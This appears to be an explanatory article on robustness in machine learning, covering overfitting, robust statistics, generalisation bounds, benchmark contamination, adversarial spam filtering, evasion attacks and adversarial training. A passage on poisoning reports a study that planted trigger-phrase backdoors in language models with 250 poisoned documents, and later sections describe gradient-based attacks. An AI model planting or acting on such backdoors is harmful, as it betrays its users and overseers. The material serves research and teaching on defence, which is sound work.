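# What robustness means in machine learning: overfitting, adversarial attack, data privacy and generalisation

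## How learned models are tested, and what "robust" meant in statistics

In machine learning, robustness refers to several properties of a learned system, all related to whether it still behaves acceptably when something changes. Researchers who use the word differ over what changes and what has to stay the same.

An image classifier, a program that gives a photograph one label from a fixed list, can fairly be called "not robust" for four different reasons. Suppose a skin clinic builds one from 1,000 photographs of its patients' moles, to label new photographs "harmless" or "suspicious". A doctor at the clinic finds that it is often wrong about new patients, even though the clinic photographs them with the same camera in the same room. A security researcher flips the label on a photograph by altering it so slightly that nobody can see the difference. A second clinic installs the program,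 which makes many more errors there because the clinic's camera renders skin a little redder. A patient learns that an outsider who submits her photograph can work out from the program's output that it was among the original 1,000, and therefore that she attended the clinic.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

A model here is a function *f* whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the outputs agree with known labels, here the doctors' diagnoses. The search is guided by a loss, a number that scores a single output against the right answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Because this loss jumps between two values, it gives the search little guidance, so engineers usually train on a smoother one, such as minus the natural logarithm of the probability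 that the model assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 then gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30.

Training error is the average loss on the examples that the model learned from. For *n* examples, each a photograph *x*ᵢ with its label *y*ᵢ, and a loss ℓ, it is

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ).

Test error is the same average over examples held back from learning. If the clinic's model mislabels 20 of its 1,000 training photographs, its training error is 2%. If it mislabels 60 of 500 held-back photographs, its test error is 12%. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error, here 10 percentage points.

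Training error makes a model look better than it is, because the search picked parameters that do well on the training examples. A program that stored the 1,000 photographs with their diagnoses, and output "harmless" for anything else, would have a training error of zero. If half of all moles were suspicious, its test error would be about 50%. A small gap between training and test error doesn't show that a model is good, since a program that output "harmless" for every photograph would have an error near 50% on both sets and a gap near zero.

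The clinic wants to know the expected loss, E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], where E is the average over all the photographs it might ever take. Nobody can compute this without knowing the source of the photographs, so the engineers estimate it from the test set. With 500 test photographs and an error of 12%, chance alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The estimate also becomes unreliable if the engineers keep consulting the test set while they choose among models, because the test set is then part of the training.

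All of this assumes that training, test and later examples come independently from one unchanging source. This is the same-distribution assumption, which the literature abbreviates to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". It can fail in two ways. If the clinic takes ten photographs of one mole and puts five in the training set and five in the test set, the examples are not independent, and the test error will be too low. If the photographs come from the second clinic's camera, the source has changed, and a test error measured at the first clinic may not describe the model's performance at the second.

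### Robust statistics

Worries like these gave "robust" its technical meaning. In 1947 the statistician George Box took a summer job in an industrial laboratory that flexed samples of rubber and plastic until they broke, or wore them down and weighed them. His methods assumed that errors were independent and followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. Box (1981) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he doubted both assumptions. Breaking strength depends on the weakest point in a sample, so there was little reason to expect it to follow a normal distribution, and successive measurements of wear on the same sample are bound to be correlated.

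Box's 1953 paper compared two families of tests. Tests of whether several groups have the same mean were fairly insensitive to non-normal errors, while tests of whether the groups have the same variance (the same spread) were extremely sensitive to them. Comparisons of means usually assume equal variances, so analysts would often run a variance test first, even though it was more easily upset by non-normal errors than the comparison itself. Box likened this to putting out in a rowing boat to learn whether the sea is calm enough for a liner. By his own account, this was the first paper to use "robust" to mean insensitive to violated assumptions. *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003) quotes his view that robustness mattered more in practice than a test's having the greatest possible power (the best chance of detecting a real difference). Box (1979) later limited the definition to the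 kinds of departure from ideal assumptions that occur in practice.

Box supplied the word, but most people credit John Tukey and Peter Huber with the field, according to Stigler (2010). Tukey's contribution of 1960 was a small model of dirty data. Take a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and replace a fraction ε of it by a normal distribution with the same mean and three times the spread:

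(1 − ε) N(0, 1) + ε N(0, 9).

The second number in each bracket is the variance, so 9 means a standard deviation of 3. Tukey then compared two ways of estimating spread. The standard deviation squares each deviation from the mean, averages the squares and takes the root, and the mean deviation averages the absolute deviations. On perfectly normal data the standard deviation is more precise. The mean deviation has an efficiency of 88%, meaning that it needs about 100 observations to match the precision of the standard deviation with 88. The ranking reverses when about 0.18% of the observations, or two in a thousand, come from the wider distribution. (Tukey printed 0.018, and Huber later corrected the figure to 0.0018, as Kafadar notes.) These observations need not look like errors, because about two thirds of the values from the wider distribution fall within 3 units of the mean, where a reader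 of the data would hardly notice them.

Tukey drew from this a distinction that Box had not needed, between robustness of validity and robustness of efficiency. A method can have either without the other. A test with robustness of validity alone keeps its advertised rate of false alarms when its assumptions fail, but may waste most of the information in the data.

The damage is easy to see in a small sample. The values 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have a mean of 10 and a median (the middle value in order) of 10. If the 11 is replaced by 1,000, perhaps through a typing error, the mean becomes 1,039 / 5 = 207.8, but the median is still 10.

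The textbook section *Robust estimators* describes the usual rule for removing outliers, which is to discard anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, and explains that outliers can hide from this rule by distorting both the mean and the standard deviation. In the example, the standard deviation is about 443, so 1,000 lies less than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean and is kept. Tukey preferred methods that give extreme values little weight from the start. Trimming drops the largest and smallest values before averaging. Winsorizing, which he named after his colleague Charles Winsor, replaces them with the next largest and smallest values, because the direction of an extreme observation may be informative even when its size is not. Applied to one value at each end, both methods give a mean of 10 for the corrupted sample.

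Huber's estimator of 1964 put the compromise on a theoretical footing. The mean is the number θ that minimises the sum of squared deviations from the data, and the median minimises the sum of absolute deviations. Huber used the square for small deviations and the absolute value for large ones. With *u* for the deviation of an observation from θ, and *k* for the threshold between small and large, the loss is

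*u*²/2 if |*u*| ≤ *k*, and *k*|*u*| − *k*²/2 if |*u*| > *k*.

This caps the influence of any single observation at *k*. With *k* = 2, the clean sample gives 10, the same as the mean. In the corrupted sample, the 1,000 contributes 2 and the other four values contribute their actual deviations from θ, so the estimate solves (9 − θ) + 3(10 − θ) + 2 = 0, which gives θ = 10.25. Replacing the 1,000 with a million would not change the estimate. A very large *k* gives the mean, and as *k* shrinks towards zero the estimate approaches the median.

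Huber also proved that this compromise is optimal in the worst case. He kept Tukey's mixture but let the contaminating distribution be any unknown symmetric one. He showed that an estimator of this form, with a threshold that depends on ε, has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples.

A cruder measure, the breakdown point, is the share of the data that can be arbitrarily bad before the estimate can be too. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the finite-sample version to David Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. Sources define it in two ways. The lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) use the largest fraction of bad data that an estimator can withstand, which for five values is 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median. *Breakdown and Groups* uses the smallest fraction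 that can ruin the estimate, which gives 1/5 and 3/5. Huber's estimator has the same breakdown point as the median under either definition.

Under the first convention, no estimator that shifts with its data (add 5 to every value, and the estimate rises by 5) can reach a breakdown point of one half. If half the values lie near 10 and half near 1,010, the sample could be a corrupted version of one centred on either value, and no estimate can stay close to both. This limit does not apply to an estimator that does not depend on its data. According to the lecture notes, a statistic confined to a bounded range has a breakdown point of 1. A procedure that always returns 10 therefore has a breakdown point of 1, although it is useless unless the answer happens to be 10. A breakdown point is informative only about estimators that also work on clean data.

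### The word in software engineering

In engineering, the 1990 glossary of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component keeps working correctly under "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". This wording is still in use. Shahrokni and Feldt (2013) started from it in their review of research on software robustness, and Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, found it in an international standard last published in 2017.

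This definition depends on what counts as "invalid". Ladkin gives the example of a hospital database that accepts body temperatures between 35 and 38 degrees. An entry of 34 is invalid, and robust software will catch it. If a nurse measures 38 and types 36, the entry is wrong but valid, so the definition does not cover it. He adds that engineers have mature techniques for ruling out run-time errors altogether, and that software built with them is perfectly robust by this standard. Such software may still compute the wrong result from valid input.

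Any grid of numbers of the right size and range is a valid input to the clinic's image classifier, so the tampered photograph and the photograph from the redder camera are both valid. Software that never crashed and rejected every malformed file would meet the IEEE definition as Ladkin reads it, but could still mislabel both photographs.

### Average and worst cases, training data and inputs

Two distinctions help to keep these uses apart. One is between average-case and worst-case questions. Suppose that a tester makes ten versions of each of 100 photographs, differing only in brightness. Classifier A errs on exactly one version of every photograph. Classifier B errs on all ten versions of ten photographs and on nothing else. Both are wrong on 100 pictures out of 1,000, so that their average error is 10%. But if an opponent may choose which version to submit, classifier A fails on every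 photograph and classifier B still fails on only ten. In symbols, the average-case question concerns E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], and the worst-case question concerns

E[max ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*)],

where the maximum runs over all the permitted versions *x*′ of *x*. The answer depends on what one permits.

Robust statistics includes both average-case and worst-case questions. Tukey fixed the contaminating distribution and asked how estimators perform on average on data drawn from the mixture. Huber considered the most harmful contamination possible within a fixed share of the data. The breakdown point goes further, as it is defined for bad values that an opponent chooses one by one.

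The other distinction is whether the change is in the data a model learns from or in the inputs it receives in use. The corrupted sample of five is the first kind, because the estimate is learned from the sample. Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* describes how the classical remedy performs when each observation is a long list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. If an opponent controls a fraction ε of normally distributed training data, taking the median of each coordinate separately can leave an error proportional to ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of coordinates. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, √*d* is 100. Tukey's generalised median, a point with about half the data on either side of it in every direction, reduces the error to the order of ε, but computing it exactly is intractable in general. Faster methods look for directions in which the data are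 suspiciously spread out and give less weight to the points responsible.

None of this protects a model trained on clean photographs against a tampered photograph that arrives after training. The security researcher's complaint is about the worst inputs the model could meet in use. The second clinic's complaint is also about inputs in use, but it concerns average error on photographs from a new source, with no opponent involved. The patient's complaint is about the training data, specifically how much the model's behaviour depends on her record. Differential privacy limits that dependence for every record, so it is a worst-case guarantee. The complaint of the doctor at the first clinic concerns new photographs from the same camera, which nobody has tampered with.

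## Robustness as freedom from overfitting

The first clinic's model has a training error of 2% and a test error of 12%, on photographs from a single camera. A learning theorist would suspect overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted accidents of its 1,000 photographs, such as a few wrong diagnoses or a hair crossing several of the suspicious moles. A different 1,000 patients would have brought different accidents and produced a different model. In that sense the model is fragile, much as the mean of five numbers is fragile when one of them is a typing error. Such theorists treat a small generalisation gap as the first kind of robustness a model needs, because a model that fails on new examples from the same source can hardly be trusted when the source changes.

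### Penalties as protection against disturbed data

The usual remedy for overfitting is regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the training loss and so favours simpler models. In linear regression, minimising this penalised loss can be the same computation as minimising the loss under the worst-case error in the data.

Suppose the clinic predicts how much a mole will grow in a year from a weighted sum of measured features. The table *A* has one row per patient and one column per feature, *b* lists the observed growth, and *w* lists the weights. Least squares chooses *w* to minimise ‖*b* − *Aw*‖, the square root of the sum of the squared prediction errors. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) assumed that *A* and *b* contain unknown errors of bounded size, and minimised the largest value of ‖*b* − *Aw*‖ that these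 data errors could cause. They showed that this method can be interpreted as Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises ‖*w*‖. The assumed size of the data errors then determines the strength of the penalty, which analysts otherwise have to tune.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, changed the shape of the disturbance. They let an opponent add to each column *i* of the table any vector δᵢ of length at most *c*ᵢ, as if each feature came from an instrument with its own error. With Δ for the table of these disturbances, the analyst has to solve

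min over *w* of [ max over Δ of ‖*b* − (*A* + Δ)*w*‖ ],

and they proved that this is equivalent to

min over *w* of [ ‖*b* − *Aw*‖ + Σ *c*ᵢ|*w*ᵢ| ].

With equal *c*ᵢ, this is the lasso, a standard method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The lasso usually squares the first term, but this only changes the strength of the penalty needed. The proof has two steps. The disturbances change the residual by Σ *w*ᵢδᵢ, whose length cannot exceed Σ *c*ᵢ|*w*ᵢ|, so the worst case is no larger than the penalised sum. The opponent can reach that sum by pointing every δᵢ along the existing residual, with whichever sign makes the residual longer. If the residual has length 3, the weights are 2 and −0.5, and each column may be off by 1, the worst case is 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5.

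The lasso is popular because it sets many weights to exactly zero. It does so because each unit of weight on feature *i* lets the opponent add *c*ᵢ to the error, so a feature gets a nonzero weight only if it reduces the residual by more than *c*ᵢ per unit of weight.

Other limits on the opponent lead to other penalties. Limiting the total disturbance to the table, instead of the disturbance to each column, gives El Ghaoui and Lebret's penalty on the length of *w*. The elastic net combines both penalties, and *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) interprets the strengths of the two penalties as allowances for two kinds of error, one confined to single features and one spread over the whole table.

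None of this shows that real tables contain such errors. An analyst who believes in instrument error and one who just wants few features will compute the same weights. The theorem also covers only the training table, not a new patient's measurements.

### Stability when one example changes

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, considered a different disturbance, the loss of one whole example. Write *f*ₛ for the model that an algorithm learns from a training set *S*, and *f*ₛ₋ᵢ for the model it learns from the same set without example *i*. The algorithm has uniform stability β if

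|ℓ(*f*ₛ, *z*) − ℓ(*f*ₛ₋ᵢ, *z*)| ≤ β

for every training set, every *i* and every possible example *z*. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

The connection with overfitting is an identity. Take a new photograph, and compare the loss on it when the training set does not contain it with the loss when it has taken the place of one of the training photographs. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that the average of this difference equals the average generalisation gap. A gap of 10 percentage points therefore means that, on average, being in the training set lowers a photograph's error by 10 points. If no single example matters much, the gap has to be small on average. They then proved that it is also small with high probability. For *n* independent training examples and losses between 0 and *M*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

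expected loss ≤ training error + 2β + (4*n*β + *M*)√(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)).

Because of the factor 4*n*β, this bound is useful only if β shrinks about as fast as 1/*n*. Regularised methods achieve that. For the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, β is at most 1/(2λ*n*), where λ is the strength of the penalty and the inputs have length at most 1. With *n* = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, the allowance for the gap is about 0.037. With λ = 0.01 it is about 2.5, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Stronger regularisation gives a better guarantee but usually raises the training error.

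Bousquet and Elisseeff wrote that algorithms which simply minimise training error are not stable in their sense, and that a stable algorithm must tolerate a significant number of training errors.

The lasso is protected against disturbed columns but not against a missing row, because Xu and colleagues proved that an algorithm which favours sparse solutions (those with many zero weights) cannot be stable. For example, when two features are almost identical, removing one patient may shift all the weight from one feature to the other, which changes the prediction for any new patient in whom the two features differ.

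### Xu and Mannor's definition of a robust algorithm

Two of the lasso paper's authors went on to make "robust" itself a term of learning theory. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start from the idea that a model should do about as well on a new example as on a similar training example. An example here is a photograph together with its label. An algorithm is (*K*, ε)-robust if one can divide the space of all possible examples into *K* cells, fixed without looking at the training data, such that whenever a training example *s* and any other example *z* lie in the same cell,

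|ℓ(*f*ₛ, *s*) − ℓ(*f*ₛ, *z*)| ≤ ε,

where the subscript of *f* stands for the whole training set. Stability compares two models on one example. This definition compares one model's losses on two examples.

With the same-distribution assumption and losses between 0 and *M*, Xu and Mannor proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|expected loss − training error| ≤ ε + *M*√((2*K* ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/*n*).

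The ε term covers differences within cells. The second term covers the chance that the training set has too many examples from some cells and too few from others. With *M* = 1, *n* = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and *K* = 100, the second term is √((138.6 + 6.0)/10,000), or about 0.12. If *K* rises to 10,000, it is about 1.18, which exceeds *M*, so the bound is useless.

Images need far more cells than that. Recording only whether each pixel of a 10-by-10 picture is dark or light already gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells, about 10³⁰. Coarser cells reduce *K*, but they group less similar examples together and so raise ε. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) describes this trade-off and concludes that such bounds are generally not tight. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) nevertheless lists applications from facial recognition to deep networks,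 and attributes interest in the approach partly to how natural the ε term is.

Xu and Mannor also proved that a weaker version of their property is both necessary and sufficient for the gap to vanish as the training set grows, and they inferred that robustness is fundamental to learning. The full property is not necessary, however. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out that a model that generalises well may come from an algorithm that is not robust. Robustness in this sense also doesn't imply a good model. The program that outputs "harmless" for everything needs only two cells, one for each true label, and has ε = 0.

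### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that made much of this theory seem irrelevant, at least to neural networks. Wilson (2025) describes it in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* while arguing against the lesson that most people drew from it. Zhang's group trained image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels, and the networks fitted them all. With ten classes, as in the widely used CIFAR-10 collection, no model can achieve an error below 90% on new random labels, so the gap between training and test error is about 90 percentage points. The same kind of network generalises well when trained on the true labels.

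Much of the older theory estimates the gap from the range of models an algorithm could produce. Rademacher complexity measures how well those models can fit random labels, and VC dimension is the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. Neither measure depends on whether the labels are true, so a bound built on them must also hold for the random labels and cannot go below 90 points, even where the actual gap is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, and that useful ones must also draw on facts about the trained model, the data or the training algorithm.

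Uniform stability has the same problem, because it is a worst case over all training sets, including those with random labels. With random labels, a network's loss on an example depends almost entirely on whether it was trained on that example, so β is close to its maximum. The average identity still holds, but it does not explain why the gap is small for true labels.

When Zhang's group altered only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of altered labels rose. In a 2020 paper, Peter Bartlett and colleagues called good prediction despite a perfect fit to noisy data "benign overfitting", and found it in linear regression as well. The name is awkward because benign overfitting isn't overfitting if that means much higher error on new examples. Wilson uses the term differently, for a model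 that can fit pure noise and still generalises well on structured data.

### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model gains parameters. It falls while the model captures real structure and rises once the model starts fitting chance patterns in the training data. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described double descent, in which test error peaks near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows further. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues studied the same curve in deep networks.

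Linear regression gives some idea of the cause. With as many weights as examples, there is usually exactly one way to fit the data perfectly, including the noise, and it may need extreme weights. With more weights than examples, there are infinitely many perfect fits, and standard methods find the one with the smallest weights. If there is a single training example with target 10, and every feature equals 1, a model with one feature needs a weight of 10. With four features, the smallest weights are 2.5 each, and the weight vector has a Euclidean length of 5. With a hundred features, they are 0.1 each, and the length is 1. All three models fit the example perfectly, but those with more features depend less on any single feature.

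### Whether older theory already explained this

Wilson argues that none of these findings required a new theory of generalisation. He notes that double descent goes back at least to a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues, and that Belkin's paper included examples without neural networks. He reproduces benign overfitting with a polynomial of degree 150, under a penalty that grows with the power of each term. On simple data, the low powers suffice and the coefficients of the high powers stay close to zero, but on pure noise the polynomial uses the high powers to pass through every point. The model can fit almost anything, but the penalty favours simple solutions where they fit equally well. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, rather than a hard limit on what the model can represent.

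The theory he has in mind assigns each possible model *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training error + *M*√((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*)).

If shorter descriptions get more weight, a model whose file compresses to *C* bits has a weight *P*(*h*) of roughly 2 to the power −*C*. The bound then depends on the compressed size of the trained model, not on how many models the architecture could express. The related PAC-Bayes bounds use a distribution over models instead of a single model.

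CIFAR-10's training set has *n* = 50,000 images. With *M* = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term of the bound is about 15 for a model with a million parameters stored uncompressed at 32 bits each, and 0.24 for a model that compresses to 1,000 bytes. A model that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits, which raises the term to 1.07. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for random labels, as it should, but can give one for true labels if the trained network compresses well. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used a bound of this kind to certify, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

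*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that such certificates measure the quality of the compression and do not explain why the original network generalises. Compression raises the training error, which is often almost zero in the original network, and the bounds become tight by accepting that higher error. The paper also reports that the complexity term in Lotfi's bounds barely changes as the training set grows, although a good measure should reflect how much easier a problem becomes with more data.

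This is a strong objection to compression bounds, but it does not refute Wilson's case. The same paper finds that another PAC-Bayes bound is tight and correctly ranks three image datasets by difficulty (in two-class versions). That bound is based on the probability that a model would generate the training data before it has learned anything, a quantity Wilson also relies on. His argument seems right about what the old bounds can distinguish, but why training finds simple solutions is still an open question, and he concedes that nobody fully understands why larger networks prefer more compressible ones.

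Zero training error and a huge number of parameters do not prove that a model is fragile, so the doctor has to check its error on held-back photographs. A small gap between that error and the training error is only an average over ordinary inputs, so it does not rule out leakage of individual records or the separate overfitting that appears when engineers train on deliberately altered inputs.

### When the test itself is compromised

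Results on held-back data can also be misleading. Researchers re-created the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because they worried that developers had tuned their models to the public test set. A more direct problem with language models is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions and their answers. The test error is then partly a training error, so the generalisation gap can't be measured.

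OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a prominent coding benchmark, which consists of 500 real problems from 12 public Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it does not see. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

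Engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution could lack. One required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty. Faulty tests lower scores even for a model that has never seen the benchmark.

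OpenAI separately checked for contamination, which raises scores. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce the original human fix, or the exact wording of the description, for at least some problems, which shows that they had been exposed to the benchmark. OpenAI's claim that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure is plausible, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

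The two defects can partly cancel in the total score, because a model that has memorised the original repair can supply details that faulty tests require but the problem description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and in its written reasoning the model correctly recalled the software version that introduced it. If all 82 faulty problems were impossible without such knowledge, a model with no exposure to the benchmark could score at most 83.6%.

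## Robustness as resistance to an adversary

For security researchers, a robust model is one that still gives the right answer when someone who wants it to fail chooses the input. The researcher who flipped the label on a mole photograph can accept the doctor's measurements, because the clinic's test error of 12% describes photographs that patients happened to bring in. The altered photograph may be so unlikely that it would never appear in a test set of 500, or even 500 million, in which case it adds almost nothing to the average error. An attacker can still find it by searching for inputs that make the model fail.

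### Spam filters

This concern is older than deep learning. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that spammers rewrite their emails in response to the filter. Methods already existed for data that drift over time, but they did not account for drift caused by the filter itself. The paper therefore described classification as a game between two players, each with gains and losses. In its main experiment, the spammer gained 20 points for each spam that got through and lost 1 point for each word added, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile.

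The filter used naive Bayes, a standard method that scores a message by adding up a number for each word. The number is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate email, and the filter blocks any message whose total exceeds a threshold. The spammer's best plan is to add the words with the most negative numbers until the total falls below the threshold. The test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. When blocking a legitimate message was penalised ten times as heavily as missing a spam, the filter missed 94 spams before the attack and all 481 after it.

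Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's strategy. For each message, it estimates the probability that a spammer produced it by disguising another message with the least effort. This filter missed 93 spams and blocked no legitimate messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164 spams, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

These figures assume that each player knows the other's costs and that the spammer is still attacking the old filter. When both sides kept adapting, the new filter stayed ahead of the ordinary one, but its performance kept swinging between two levels. The innocent words that the spammer added became typical of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and then they looked innocent again.

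### Threat models and poisoning

A claim that a model resists attack means little unless it specifies which attacks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a threat model by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The attacker may want to get one malicious item past a detector, make a system useless to its legitimate users, or extract private information from it.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. A gray-box attacker typically knows what kind of model it is and can train a substitute on similar data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Biggio and Roli warn that even a black-box attacker has some knowledge, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels. Attackers also differ in capability, which covers what data they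 can change and within what limits. For instance, a malware author can't make changes that stop the program from doing its damage.

Altering inputs after training, as the security researcher did, is called evasion. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. The typing error that turned 11 into 1,000 had the same effect by accident. A poisoner may also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until an input contains a trigger the poisoner chose.

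In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted backdoors in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, which is how robust statistics usually measures contamination. The larger models were therefore not protected by their larger datasets. The researchers did not establish whether such a backdoor survives the further training that developers normally give a model before release.

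### How attackers find adversarial examples

In a naive Bayes filter, anyone who knows the numbers can read off the most useful words. More complicated models offer no such list, and some earlier results had suggested that they were harder to evade. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, gave a general method for attacking them. It works on any model with a score *g*(*x*) that varies smoothly with the input, where a high score means "malicious". Starting from a malicious file *x*₀, the attacker tries to

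minimise *g*(*x*) subject to *d*(*x*, *x*₀) ≤ *d*ₘₐₓ,

where *d* measures how far the altered file is from the original. The gradient of *g* gives the effect on the score of a small change in each input. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, pulls the file back if it has moved further than *d*ₘₐₓ, and repeats until the score stops falling. It pays to go well past the threshold, because the defender could catch a file that only just crosses it by adjusting the threshold slightly.

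Biggio and colleagues tried this on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but can't easily remove any. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that fewer than ten added keywords could defeat a linear detector, and that these attacks were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors were vulnerable too. An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can run the same search on a substitute model, but the search may reach regions with no training data, where the substitute poorly predicts how the real detector behaves. Biggio and colleagues countered this by adding a term that favours files resembling known legitimate ones.

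Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and called the altered images "adversarial examples". Given an image *x* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that produces that label:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*,

with every pixel of *x* + *r* kept between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One of their networks for handwritten digits had a training error of zero and a test error of 1.64%. Changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel were enough to bring its accuracy to 0%. By contrast, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left 51% of them correctly classified. Measuring the generalisation gap would not have revealed the problem.

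Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fooled others, including networks trained on entirely different images, so overfitting to a particular training set is unlikely to explain them. When images were altered by an average of 0.14 per pixel to fool a heavily regularised linear model, the network just described misclassified 48.1% of them. With random noise of about twice that size, its error was 5%. Heavy regularisation did make the linear model harder to fool. It raised the change needed to bring the model's accuracy to zero from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%.

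Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which many people had taken for a flaw peculiar to deep networks. For example, a linear model might have 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and answer "suspicious" when the weighted sum, or score, is positive. If a photograph scores 0.8, an attacker can change the answer to "harmless" by moving every input by 0.1, up where the weight is negative and down where it is positive. Each move lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1.0, to −0.2. If the directions were random, most of the moves would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03.

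If each input changes by ε, the worst shift in the score is ε Σ|*w*ᵢ| and the typical random shift is ε√(Σ*w*ᵢ²). Suppose a second model has ten weights of size 0.1 and all the others are zero. Its typical random shift is also 0.03, but its worst shift is only 0.1, which leaves a score of 0.8 safely positive. A tester who adds random noise can't tell these two models apart. The lasso also penalises Σ|*w*ᵢ|, so in linear models a penalty that protects against errors in the training table also limits this kind of attack.

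Deep networks are more vulnerable to an attacker than to random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains that the boundary between two labels is usually far from an image in random directions but very close in a few particular ones. Random noise almost never points in those directions, but an attacker can find them by following the gradient.

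### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train on adversarial examples. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave this approach its standard form, which is to choose the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ], with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖_∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. This is the worst-case loss from earlier, where the permitted versions are all images within ε of the original. The usual ε for small colour images is 8/255, so each colour value can change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

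For a linear model the inner maximum has an exact formula, because the worst change moves the score by ε Σ|*w*ᵢ|. For a deep network, engineers have to search for it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical procedure:

1. Take a training image and add a small random change to each value, within the limit of 8/255.
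2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in the image.
3. Move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten moves in all.
6. Adjust the model's parameters to lower its loss on the altered image, and go on to the next images.

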